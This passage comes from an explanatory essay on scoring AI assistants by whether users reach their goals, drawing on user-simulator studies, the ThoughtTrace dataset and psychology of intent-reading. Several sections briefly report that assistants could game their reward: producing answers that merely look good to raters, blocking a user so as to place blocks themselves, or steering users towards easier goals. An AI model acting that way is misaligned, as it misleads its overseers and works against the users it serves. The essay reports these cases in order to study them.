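Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of training also gives an assistant less reason to deceive. Human raters can mistake a bad answer for a good one, so an assistant trained on their ratings may learn to produce answers that look good. If its reward instead depends on whether a program passes tests the user can't see, it has a reason to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed.

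### Goals in conversation

Checking whether a conversation gave someone what they wanted is harder than checking whether a house matches its plan. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and pursues a goal the assistant can't see. It scores a possible reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation. The score rises with success at the task and with another model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and falls as the conversation gets longer. A question that achieves nothing immediately can therefore score well if it leads to a better document two turns later.

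They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained model solved 13% of coding problems, compared with 11% for the instructed model, and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5%. On document writing, similarity to a target article rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale, although a good article in different words would score badly on this measure. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time.

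The trained model also asked more questions, including unnecessary ones. On a separate set of reading questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Whether users are better off depends on how much a needless question inconveniences them and how much a wrong answer harms them.

Success with simulated users doesn't guarantee success with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators. Language models scored each conversation with access to the simulated user's intent, which the assistant had to infer. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better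 than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. The role-playing model was probably too cooperative and predictable to prepare an assistant for real people. However, CollabLLM also used a role-playing model as its simulator, and its assistant did better with real people, so the result may depend on the task. Both studies collected participants' opinions of the assistants, which are only indirect evidence of whether users achieved their goals.

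Some tests score understanding and achievement separately. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) generated 1,200 everyday scenarios for 120 simulated users and measured both whether an assistant recognised what the user wanted and whether the assistant provided it. It also separated explicit intentions, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the assistant has to infer from the user's profile or circumstances. These are the scores out of 100 for four of the 14 models tested, which were current in late 2025.

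| Model | Recognised, explicit | Completed, explicit | Recognised, implicit | Completed, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 52.2 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 80.6 | 75.8 | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 76.4 | 73.3 | 44.3 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.0 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 41.3 |

Every model scored more than 20 points lower at recognising implicit intentions than explicit ones. A developer might want both recognition and fulfilment scores, because a test of recognition alone would have missed most of the difference between the models in the last two rows. Qwen3 14B recognised explicit intentions about as well as gpt-oss 120B but was five points worse at fulfilling them. When Duan and colleagues gave models longer histories of a user's life, the models completed explicit intentions about as often as before but completed fewer implicit ones.

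"Completed" here means that three language models judged from the conversation that the assistant had met the user's need. Their scores agreed well with those of three human annotators, at 0.80 on a scale similar to kappa. But the annotators were also outside raters, and the users were simulated, so the advice could not be tested in real life.

### Theory of mind and useful help

If inferring intent is a means to helping people, improving a model's theory of mind should make it more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using four techniques that raise scores on standard theory-of-mind tests. Two are prompts, one telling the model to think ahead and reflect and the other telling it to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model further, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning,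 which rewards good answers. Gong and colleagues applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They then tested the modified models on four datasets of conversations.

Two of the datasets had goals that could be checked, such as answering exam questions, writing code or editing a document with a simulated user. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without any technique and 83.4% with the best one, and all four techniques slightly lowered Llama's overall score.

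Results were better on the other two datasets, which cover counselling and emotional support. The best prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one and from 7.36 to 7.54 on the other, and both gains were statistically significant. The perspective prompt helped Llama, but both kinds of training significantly lowered its ethics ratings on both datasets.

Finally, 100 people chose a personal topic, such as a job crisis, and ranked replies from the different versions over three rounds of conversation. They showed no statistically significant preference. The GPT-4o version with the reflection prompt came first in 29% of rankings and the unmodified model in 22%.

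The study is good evidence that raising an assistant's score on story-based tests doesn't reliably make it more useful. It is weaker evidence about the value of inferring intent, because exam questions usually state the task explicitly, which leaves little intent to infer, and the study with real people included no tasks whose results could be checked.

In *Beyond Words*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where understanding the user matters more. They built 390 scenarios in which the user has a false belief, so following the instruction would not achieve the goal. For example, a programmer might keep checking a setting that is already correct because they wrongly think it is causing a bug. Models solved significantly more of the problems when the researchers told them what the user really believed, and success fell sharply when the researchers shuffled this information so that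 it no longer fitted the user. The scenarios are synthetic and a language model did the scoring, but the experiment directly changes the quality of the inference, unlike the comparison of techniques. Together the two studies suggest that understanding a user helps when a misunderstanding would otherwise prevent success, and that common theory-of-mind tests are a poor guide to which models will understand users in these cases.

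### Lucky outcomes

One objection to scoring by results is that it can reward luck and penalize the best available choice. In the example with costs, proofreading is the right policy, but 40% of users would have been happier with a rewrite. An evaluator who compared the two policies on a single user would therefore rate the worse one higher 40% of the time.

Testing more cases largely solves this problem. With ten users drawn at random, the chance that rewriting looks better falls to about 1%. An evaluator should also expect some regret from even the best assistant. If the request is the only evidence, no policy can average less than 0.8 regret, so an assistant that averages 0.8 has made no avoidable mistakes.

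A good average result doesn't show that the assistant understood anyone, though. In the example, always proofreading does best on average, and a program could do it without reading the request. That default is fine for a developer who only wants to serve these users, but it would fail with a different group. A developer who wants to measure how well an assistant infers intent needs cases that a default can't handle, such as the same request made about a report full of typos and about a clean but badly organised one. The developer could also record the assistant's belief about the goal along with the outcome, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did, to identify an assistant that got good outcomes by luck despite poor beliefs.

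### Harmful goals

A second objection is that users sometimes want things that harm other people. Suppose a user wants the report rewritten so that a manager won't notice a safety fault. In a two-player assistance game, an assistant that does this well has zero regret, because the manager isn't in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version with several people whose objectives may compete, but leave it for later work. An evaluator could add the manager's losses to the payoff, but would have to decide how much weight to give them, and the score would no longer measure only whether the user got what they wanted.

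It is simpler to score understanding a goal separately from helping with it. If a user wants to hide a fault, an assistant that recognises the plan and refuses to help has still inferred the intent correctly. The evaluator can give it credit for that and leave the case out of the average for goal achievement. Scoring by human agreement requires the same separation, since raters might all agree that the user wants to hide the fault without agreeing that the assistant should help.

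Scoring an assistant on whether users reach their goals would discourage some harms to the user, but not all. King Midas didn't want what he asked for, so an assistant scored on his goal would have had good reason not to take him literally. But people also knowingly choose things that are bad for them, such as sending an angry resignation letter at midnight. An assistant scored on goal achievement should help with the letter, perhaps after suggesting that the user wait until morning. Scoring it on the user's long-term interests instead would give it a reason to override the user's decision, and would require someone else to judge what is good for them.

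A badly designed score can also lead an assistant to harm users. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, and warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead. An assistant scored on whether users reach their goals could likewise raise its score by steering them towards easier goals. Recording the goal before the conversation starts would remove that advantage, but it would also penalise an assistant whose user changed their mind for good reasons.

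## The case for asking users what they meant

To judge whether a user reached their goal, an evaluator has to know what the goal was. Researchers can assign goals in a test, but real users bring their own, and the obvious way to learn what those goals are is to ask. If users are the authorities on their own intent, their accounts are the proper reference answer, and a label from anyone else is an estimate.

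### First-person authority

Philosophers call the special standing of people's statements about their own minds "first-person authority." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes several explanations of it. Most philosophers think that people know their own mental states by a method nobody else can use, such as introspection, and that this knowledge is more secure than their knowledge of the outside world. Few think it is infallible. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it, although she actually trusts her mother.

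Another explanation, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, is that taking people's word about their own minds is a rule of ordinary conversation. If a user says "I only wanted the typos fixed", replying "No, you didn't" would normally be out of place. This rule gives developers a reason to defer to users, but it doesn't show that users' reports of what they meant are accurate.

Intentions may be a special case because people decide what they intend. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler (2018) argues against agentialists, who trace self-knowledge to the fact that believing and intending are things people do for reasons. If agentialists are right, a user who says "I want the typos fixed" may be making a decision as much as describing one. The user would then have strong authority over what the assistant should do next, but less over what they meant earlier, because a user who had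 never considered how much rewriting they wanted may decide only when asked. The evaluator would then record an intention that didn't exist when the user sent the message.

Some philosophers think people learn about many of their own desires by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. In Krista Lawlor's example, a woman standing by her son's crib finds the words "have another" going through her mind and has to work out whether she wants another child or is daydreaming. She could get this wrong, but her thoughts and feelings give her evidence that an observer, who sees only her behaviour, lacks. Users' accounts of what they meant may therefore be good enough for scoring an assistant, since a reference answer only needs to be better than the alternatives.

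### ThoughtTrace

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected users' own accounts on a large scale. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them to get an AI assistant's help with two everyday tasks of their choice, with ten minutes for each. The assistant ran on one of 20 models, and participants didn't know which. Participants could write a note under each message they sent, giving their reasons for sending it, and under each reply, giving their reaction. The assistant never saw these notes. The study produced 2,155 conversations containing 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

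The notes contained much that users never told the assistant. GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully users' messages expressed what was in their notes. The average was 3.22 for the reasons behind a message and 2.00 for reactions to the previous reply.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether three leading models of the time could infer the contents of the notes. Each model read the conversation and wrote a one-sentence guess at the user's reason or reaction. For reactions, it also received the user's next message if there was one. A different language model scored how closely the guess matched the note in meaning, from 1 for no meaningful overlap to 5 for a full match.

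| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

A score of 3 means the guess captured part of the note but missed its core. Some of the errors were plain misreadings. One user asked for a quick meal before the gym, got a detailed answer, and wrote back that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 guessed that the user was partly dissatisfied, but in the note the user praised the reply and had no complaints.

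Other low scores are harder to blame on the model. A user who was struggling to manage their time added that people at home kept interrupting them to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed they wanted advice on handling the interruptions. In their note, the user said they felt close to a solution, had remembered another big problem, and shared it to get more personalised help. The guess scored 1 out of 5, although both accounts could be true and an assistant that acted on the guess would probably have helped. The model had described the user's immediate goal, while the user had explained why they raised the problem at that moment. An average just under 3 therefore doesn't mean the models usually misunderstood what users wanted.

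Jin and colleagues reported no comparable scores for people, so the study cannot show whether human readers would have done better or worse than the models. It also cannot show how well anyone could do, since several reasons may fit the same message equally well. The study does support asking users what they meant, because these models could not reliably recover users' thoughts from the conversation alone.

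The notes also helped to predict what users did, which suggests that participants weren't just inventing stories to satisfy the researchers. When the three models tried to predict a user's next message, the average similarity between the predicted and real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 if the models could read the notes. One user received a five-day plan for a trip to Paris and noted that it was too much. Models that saw the note predicted a request for a short list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because Jin and colleagues used only cases in which a language model had rated the notes as informative. Participants could also add notes at any time, so they may have written some reactions after sending the next message.

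The most useful result for a developer may be that the notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in users' messages. Many dissatisfied users evidently carry on without objecting. However, the interface asked participants where and why they were dissatisfied, which may have prompted some criticism they would not otherwise have thought of.

Jin and colleagues used these complaints to improve the replies, then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the improved versions. On Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, the model's win rate rose from 22.5% to 48.1% when the notes guided the improvements and to 43.6% when users' messages did. The notes supplied over twice as many complaints, which could explain the difference.

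### Knowing what one wants and knowing why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

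In another experiment, participants read a job applicant's file and judged her in four ways, including how intelligent she was and how much they liked her. They then said how five details, such as her spilling coffee at the interview, had affected each judgment. The researchers knew the true effects because they had varied the details between participants. They also asked outsiders, who had not seen the file, to predict the effects from brief descriptions. For intelligence, participants' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, and the outsiders' predictions at 0.98. For liking, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments as an outsider would, by picking causes that sound plausible. But critics who reanalysed the experiment found signs that participants had some access to their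 own reasoning.

Nisbett and Wilson limited their conclusion to mental processes. If it also covered intentions, users could tell an evaluator nothing that outside raters couldn't. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings and plans, and that someone may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention when an observer doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later went further, writing that the original argument was wrong about responses that people consciously cause.

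An evaluator should ask users what result they wanted, and put less trust in their explanations of why they preferred one reply to another. A user can probably say that they wanted a shorter report, but if they chose the second of two drafts, they may not know that its position on the screen influenced them.

### Accepting the wrong result

People can also lose track of what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned later.

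Participants usually explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so their first preference still had some influence. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar experiment with jam and tea, in which participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain the effect, since according to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the swap in experiments that account for attention and engagement.

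A user who asked for proofreading and received a rewrite might likewise accept it and explain why it was what they wanted. This is less likely when the difference matters to them. Few people choosing between strangers' faces have a further purpose, whereas a writer attached to their own phrasing would soon notice it was gone. Still, the experiments show that a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that someone got what they intended. Johansson and colleagues could detect the errors only because participants had pointed to a face before the swap.

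### Wants that users leave out

A sincere report can also be badly incomplete. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three studies in which business students listed what mattered to them in an important decision, then ticked everything that mattered on a longer list the researchers had prepared. In the third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. They ticked 14.8 items on average, but only 6.8 of these matched anything they had written themselves. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed (6.8 versus 7.4 on a nine-point scale). In the second study, 35% of students had not listed the objective they later ranked first.

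A prepared list can give people new objectives as well as remind them of ones they already had. The students didn't rate everything highly, since they gave an average of 2.9 to a decoy objective about mentoring other employees. But some objectives may have become important to them only when they read the list. Choosing an internship also involves more considerations than most requests to an assistant, so users may leave out less when they describe a small task.

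*Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments in which people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. An evaluator could therefore ask a user about length, tone and intended readers without suggesting answers. This might bring out some of the background desiderata that users would otherwise leave unsaid.

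### Goals that form during the conversation

Sometimes a request is vague because the user hasn't yet formed a goal, not because they left something out. Molinaro and colleagues argue that people often come to an AI system without a fully formed intent and discover what they want by working with it. They also cite research in which AI systems shaped users' requirements, sometimes without the users recognising it.

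In one *ThoughtTrace* conversation, a user who was starting at the gym asked for a three-day workout plan. The assistant provided it and added nutrition advice, including a target of 2,200 to 2,500 calories a day. In a private note, the user complained that they hadn't asked for nutrition advice, yet their next message asked for a five-day diet of 2,200 calories a day. The note and the message may both have accurately reported the user's thoughts. An evaluator who scored the assistant against the first request would count the advice as unwanted, while one who considered the whole conversation might conclude that it anticipated a need or created one.

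Molinaro and colleagues propose that people and AI systems share a record of goals and keep updating it. The assistant would suggest goals based on the available evidence, the user would confirm or change them, and the record would keep confirmed goals separate from inferred ones. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, so the benefits remain untested. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated goals that were equally relevant and better formulated.

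A user who confirms a goal may not have had it beforehand. If the assistant offers to shorten a report and the user says yes, the assistant now has permission to shorten it, even if the idea is new to the user. The confirmation is a good reference answer for the rest of the conversation, but it can't show that the assistant correctly inferred an existing wish.

### When to ask

The same user can give different accounts at different times, and each is useful for scoring something different.

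| Time of report | Likely errors | What it can score |
|---|---|---|
| After sending the request, before seeing the reply | The user omits some standards, or settles details they had left open | How well the assistant interpreted the request |
| After seeing the reply | The user takes the result for their original aim, or confuses liking it with having asked for it | Whether the reply met needs the user now recognises, and whether they accept a new goal |
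| Once the consequences are known | The user forgets or revises the original aim, or credits the assistant with events it didn't control | Whether the result served the wider purpose |

The best time to ask users what they meant by a request is just after they send it, when their answer can no longer change the wording and the assistant's reply has not yet influenced them. Even then, Jin and colleagues warn, people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions than they would otherwise have had. An evaluator can reduce this problem by questioning a random sample of users without telling them in advance which requests the questions will be about. The evaluator should also let users answer "I hadn't decided", so that they don't have to invent a preference.

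Waiting until after the reply to ask users what they meant can change which assistant looks better. In the earlier report example, always rewriting was right for 40 of 100 users and always proofreading for 60. Now suppose that half of the 60 users who get an unwanted rewrite are impressed by it and say it was what they meant, while only a tenth of the 40 who wanted a rewrite but got proofreading say the same. By users' later reports, the rewriting assistant is right for 70 people (40 + 30) and the proofreading one for 64 (60 + 4). These shares are invented, but an evaluator could estimate the real ones by asking a random half of the users before the reply and the rest afterwards. If the two groups' answers differed, the evaluator would know that the reply had changed what users said, but not whether they had misremembered their aim or had come to prefer something new.

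Reports collected after the user sees the reply are still useful, because the user may notice a requirement they forgot to mention. In *ThoughtTrace*, participants could write notes during or after the conversation, but they described what they expected from the assistant only after the task was over. Each note has a timestamp, so researchers could separate early notes from late ones.

Once users know the consequences, they may have trouble remembering what they originally wanted. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Similarly, a user whose manager rejected a lightly corrected report might sincerely recall having wanted a rewrite. This evidence is indirect because the experiment was about opinions, and no participant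 had seen a plan succeed or fail.

Users can say what happened to a report after they sent it off only if they are asked later. A user may be delighted with a reply on Thursday and learn on Friday that it introduced a mistake, so satisfaction can differ from success. If they then say "I should have asked for a full check of the figures", they have identified a better request for next time. The evaluator can count the missed figures against the result without changing the record of what the user asked for on Thursday.

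## How accurately people read each other's intentions

Users' own accounts have flaws, but outside raters are a good substitute only if they can tell what other people mean. To measure how well people do this, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the raters' opinions. Psychologists arrange this by telling a speaker which meaning to convey, or by recording a person's thoughts or choices and asking someone else to guess them.

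### Ambiguous messages

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey one meaning. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, yet they expected listeners to understand them 72% of the time. Listeners actually understood them 61% of the time.

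Speakers judged individual cases worse than that 11-point gap suggests. They failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings and wrongly suspected a misunderstanding in 12% of the successes. (Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but the figures are consistent only if it is the share of failures that speakers took for successes.) Listeners were no better at spotting their own mistakes and were as confident when they misunderstood as when they understood.

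Written messages lose tone of voice. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005), students sent each other statements that were either serious or sarcastic. Senders expected recipients to recognise the tone 78% of the time, but recipients did so only 56% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. With voice recordings, senders expected about the same success, and recipients were right about three-quarters of the time.

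Lau and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022). They sat 240 native Mandarin speakers back to back in pairs. One member of each pair said 12 phrases in Chinese, trying to convey a meaning the researchers had picked at random, and the other chose among four possible meanings for each phrase. "What have you been up to?", for example, could be a friendly question or a hint that the listener had been unfaithful. The researchers then played recordings of the phrases to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese but could read the phrases and their possible meanings in English.

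| Who judged whether the message got through | Thought it succeeded | Actually succeeded | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and Henly's speakers | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Kruger and colleagues' e-mail senders | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| Chinese speakers, about Chinese listeners | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| Chinese listeners, about themselves | 85% | 44% | 25% |
| Chinese speakers, about American listeners | 50% | 35% | 25% |
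| American listeners, about themselves | 65% | 35% | 25% |

The Americans did better than chance, probably because some patterns of intonation are similar across languages. But they thought they had understood almost twice as often as they had.

Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.17 for the Chinese listeners and 0.15 for the Americans, so discarding the answers people felt unsure about would have removed few of the errors. In 61% of cases, the Chinese speaker and listener both believed the phrase had been understood, but the listener had the wrong meaning in 48% of those cases.

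### Unspoken thoughts

The speakers in these experiments were trying to be understood. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed a way to measure how well people infer thoughts that others may not be trying to convey, an ability they called empathic accuracy.

*It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) used the method with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. The researchers filmed each man answering questions about himself and his opinions. He then watched the recording, paused it wherever he remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote down what it was. The researchers cut the films into clips that each ended at one of those moments and showed them to 326 White American students, who wrote down what they thought the man had been thinking.

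At least three coders compared each guess with the man's own report and scored it from 0, for different content, to 3, for capturing the gist with nothing wrong. Dividing the average by 3 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The students averaged 0.09, which is low even for this method, on which strangers typically score about 0.2 and close friends somewhat higher. These scores are not percentages of correct guesses, because a guess can earn partial credit.

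One reason for the low scores is that the men were often thinking about something other than what they were saying. One man was thinking about an idea he'd had recently while he said that he didn't like to describe himself. On a scale from 0 to 3, the match between the men's thoughts and their words averaged 0.73. Still, students who kept closer to a man's words made more accurate guesses, even about thoughts that had little to do with what he was saying.

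Hodges and Kezer describe earlier experiments that also point to the importance of words. People who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw the picture. People who read a transcript did less well, and people who saw the picture without intelligible words did worst. A rater reading a text chat therefore has the words, which are the most useful kind of evidence, but still has less evidence than someone who heard the user speak.

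Hodges and Kezer found that students guessed the thoughts of Middle Eastern men slightly more accurately when their guesses were more stereotypical. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought the stereotypes would be negative and wrong. The stereotypes probably helped because they were milder than expected. Most of those collected from a separate group of students were neutral or positive, such as being hard-working. An earlier study found that stereotypes also helped people guess the thoughts of new mothers, whom they expected to be tired and to love their babies.

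A stereotype that is roughly true of a group can help a rater who knows little about the individual. But it can also lead every rater to make the same mistake about someone who doesn't fit it. For example, raters who assume students want help with grammar may all misread a student who wants harsh criticism of their argument.

### Imagining another person's view

An obvious way to help raters would be to tell them to put themselves in the user's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described a test of understanding others to 336 people, and 68% predicted that imagining the other person's perspective would improve accuracy.

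The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from photographs or videos by naming an emotion, spotting a fake smile or detecting a lie. Those told to imagine the other person's perspective did slightly worse overall than those given no special instructions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was inconsistent across experiments, so it is better evidence that the instruction doesn't help than that it does harm.

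In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner, a friend or a stranger. Imagining the other person's perspective slightly reduced accuracy on one of three measures and had no clear effect on the other two.

Imagining another person's perspective can make people less egocentric without making them more accurate. If two people mostly agree, each can predict the other's opinions fairly well from their own, and relying less on their own may lead to more mistakes. Eyal and colleagues cite an older study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had given their own.

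The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, and others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life. The rest asked their partner about one half of the statements, the other half, or all of them.

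| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers | Predictor's own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their own strategy | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 7.4 and 6.4 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers expected this because they had chosen largely unrelated statements. Even people who asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right, because they had to turn what their partner said into numbers. The correlation of 0.81 is a better measure of how much they had learned.

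There were only about 20 couples in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the advantage of asking was still clear. But people who had only imagined their partner's day thought they had got almost as many statements right as people who had asked about every one.

Telling raters to think like the user is therefore unlikely to be enough when they label requests. They need more information about the user that is relevant to the particular request.

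### Predicting patients' wishes

Doctors often face a similar problem when a patient is too ill to make decisions. They usually ask a surrogate, who is a relative or someone the patient has chosen, what the patient would have wanted. If the surrogate is wrong, the patient may receive life-saving treatment they would have refused, or not receive treatment they would have accepted.

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate has predicted their wishes correctly. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers instead ask people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogate separately predicts their answers. In one scenario, a patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up, and the question is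 whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment preferences with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), reports a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

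These percentages can make surrogates look more perceptive than they are, because many treatment choices have a popular answer. A 2013 study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about hypothetical strokes. The pairs agreed 76.5% of the time overall, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between −0.02 and 0.18 in every scenario.

One scenario offered a drug that dissolves blood clots. Patients and surrogates each chose it 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96% of the time. Five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of them.

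Knowing a patient may add little to knowing what most people want when predicting which treatment the patient would choose. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In scenarios where both could be tested, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

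More recent predictors use machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information likely to be in medical records, and a third with more detail about personal preferences. All three models predicted these choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

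Language models can also use a person's previous choices to predict others. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) reports that GPT-4, by then an old model, predicted people's choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five of a person's earlier answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. These results don't show that GPT-4 predicts better than relatives do, because the 68% accuracy for surrogates comes from different questions. Starke and colleagues' comparison is stronger because their models and the partners made predictions about the same people.

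Asking helped couples predict opinions while earlier discussions didn't help surrogates, perhaps because the couples discussed the exact statements a few minutes before the test. A family conversation about "not being kept alive by machines" may leave open whether the patient would accept a ventilator for a week. The medical evidence is also mixed. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with much greater accuracy, but *I Wish I Knew* (2025) describes later research in which neither discussion nor formal planning reliably helped.

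### Sources of error

People often use their own views as a starting point for guessing someone else's, which psychologists call egocentric projection. How well it works depends on how similar the two people are. Suppose 70% of users and 70% of raters would want light editing when they ask for a report to be cleaned up, and the rest would want a rewrite. Raters who assume that users share their preference would be right 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while raters who always guess "light editing" would be right 70% of the time.

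The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging how things look to someone who doesn't know it. It can produce an illusion of transparency, in which people think their thoughts and intentions are more obvious to others than they are. For example, someone who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" and means that the man is on the bicycle may hear a clear pause after "woman" that the listener doesn't notice. A user may leave out an important detail because the request already seems clear to them. Someone who writes a test question and its answer may likewise overestimate how easily a reader could work the answer out.

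The curse of knowledge doesn't explain all the overconfidence in the experiments. Keysar and Henly played recordings of their speakers to people who knew the intended meanings but had taken no part in the exchange. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how often listeners understood. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking makes it harder to notice ambiguity. Listeners are also overconfident about their own understanding, even though they don't know the speaker's intention. Lau and colleagues think incomplete feedback may be part of the reason, because people who misunderstand something often never find out.

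Observers can also read too much character or purpose into what someone does. In an experiment by Jones and Harris (1967), people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take. Rosset (2008) found that people judged more of the ambiguous actions they were shown to be deliberate when they had to answer quickly. A rater might similarly take a curt message as a sign of annoyance, or a missing instruction as a deliberate choice, when in fact the user was typing on a phone in a hurry.

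### What more raters can and cannot fix

Suppose a request has two possible readings, and five raters who make their mistakes independently each have the same probability p of choosing the right one. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. With 25 raters, these figures are about 85% and 15%. Adding raters makes the majority more accurate when each rater is usually right, and less accurate when each is usually wrong.

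Raters can be right more than half the time on average and still misread most misleading requests. For example, if each rater has an 80% chance of reading an ordinary request correctly but only a 20% chance with a misleading one, and 30 of 100 requests are misleading, their average accuracy is 62%.

| Number of raters | Majority right on ordinary requests | Majority right on misleading requests | Overall |
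|---|---|---|---|
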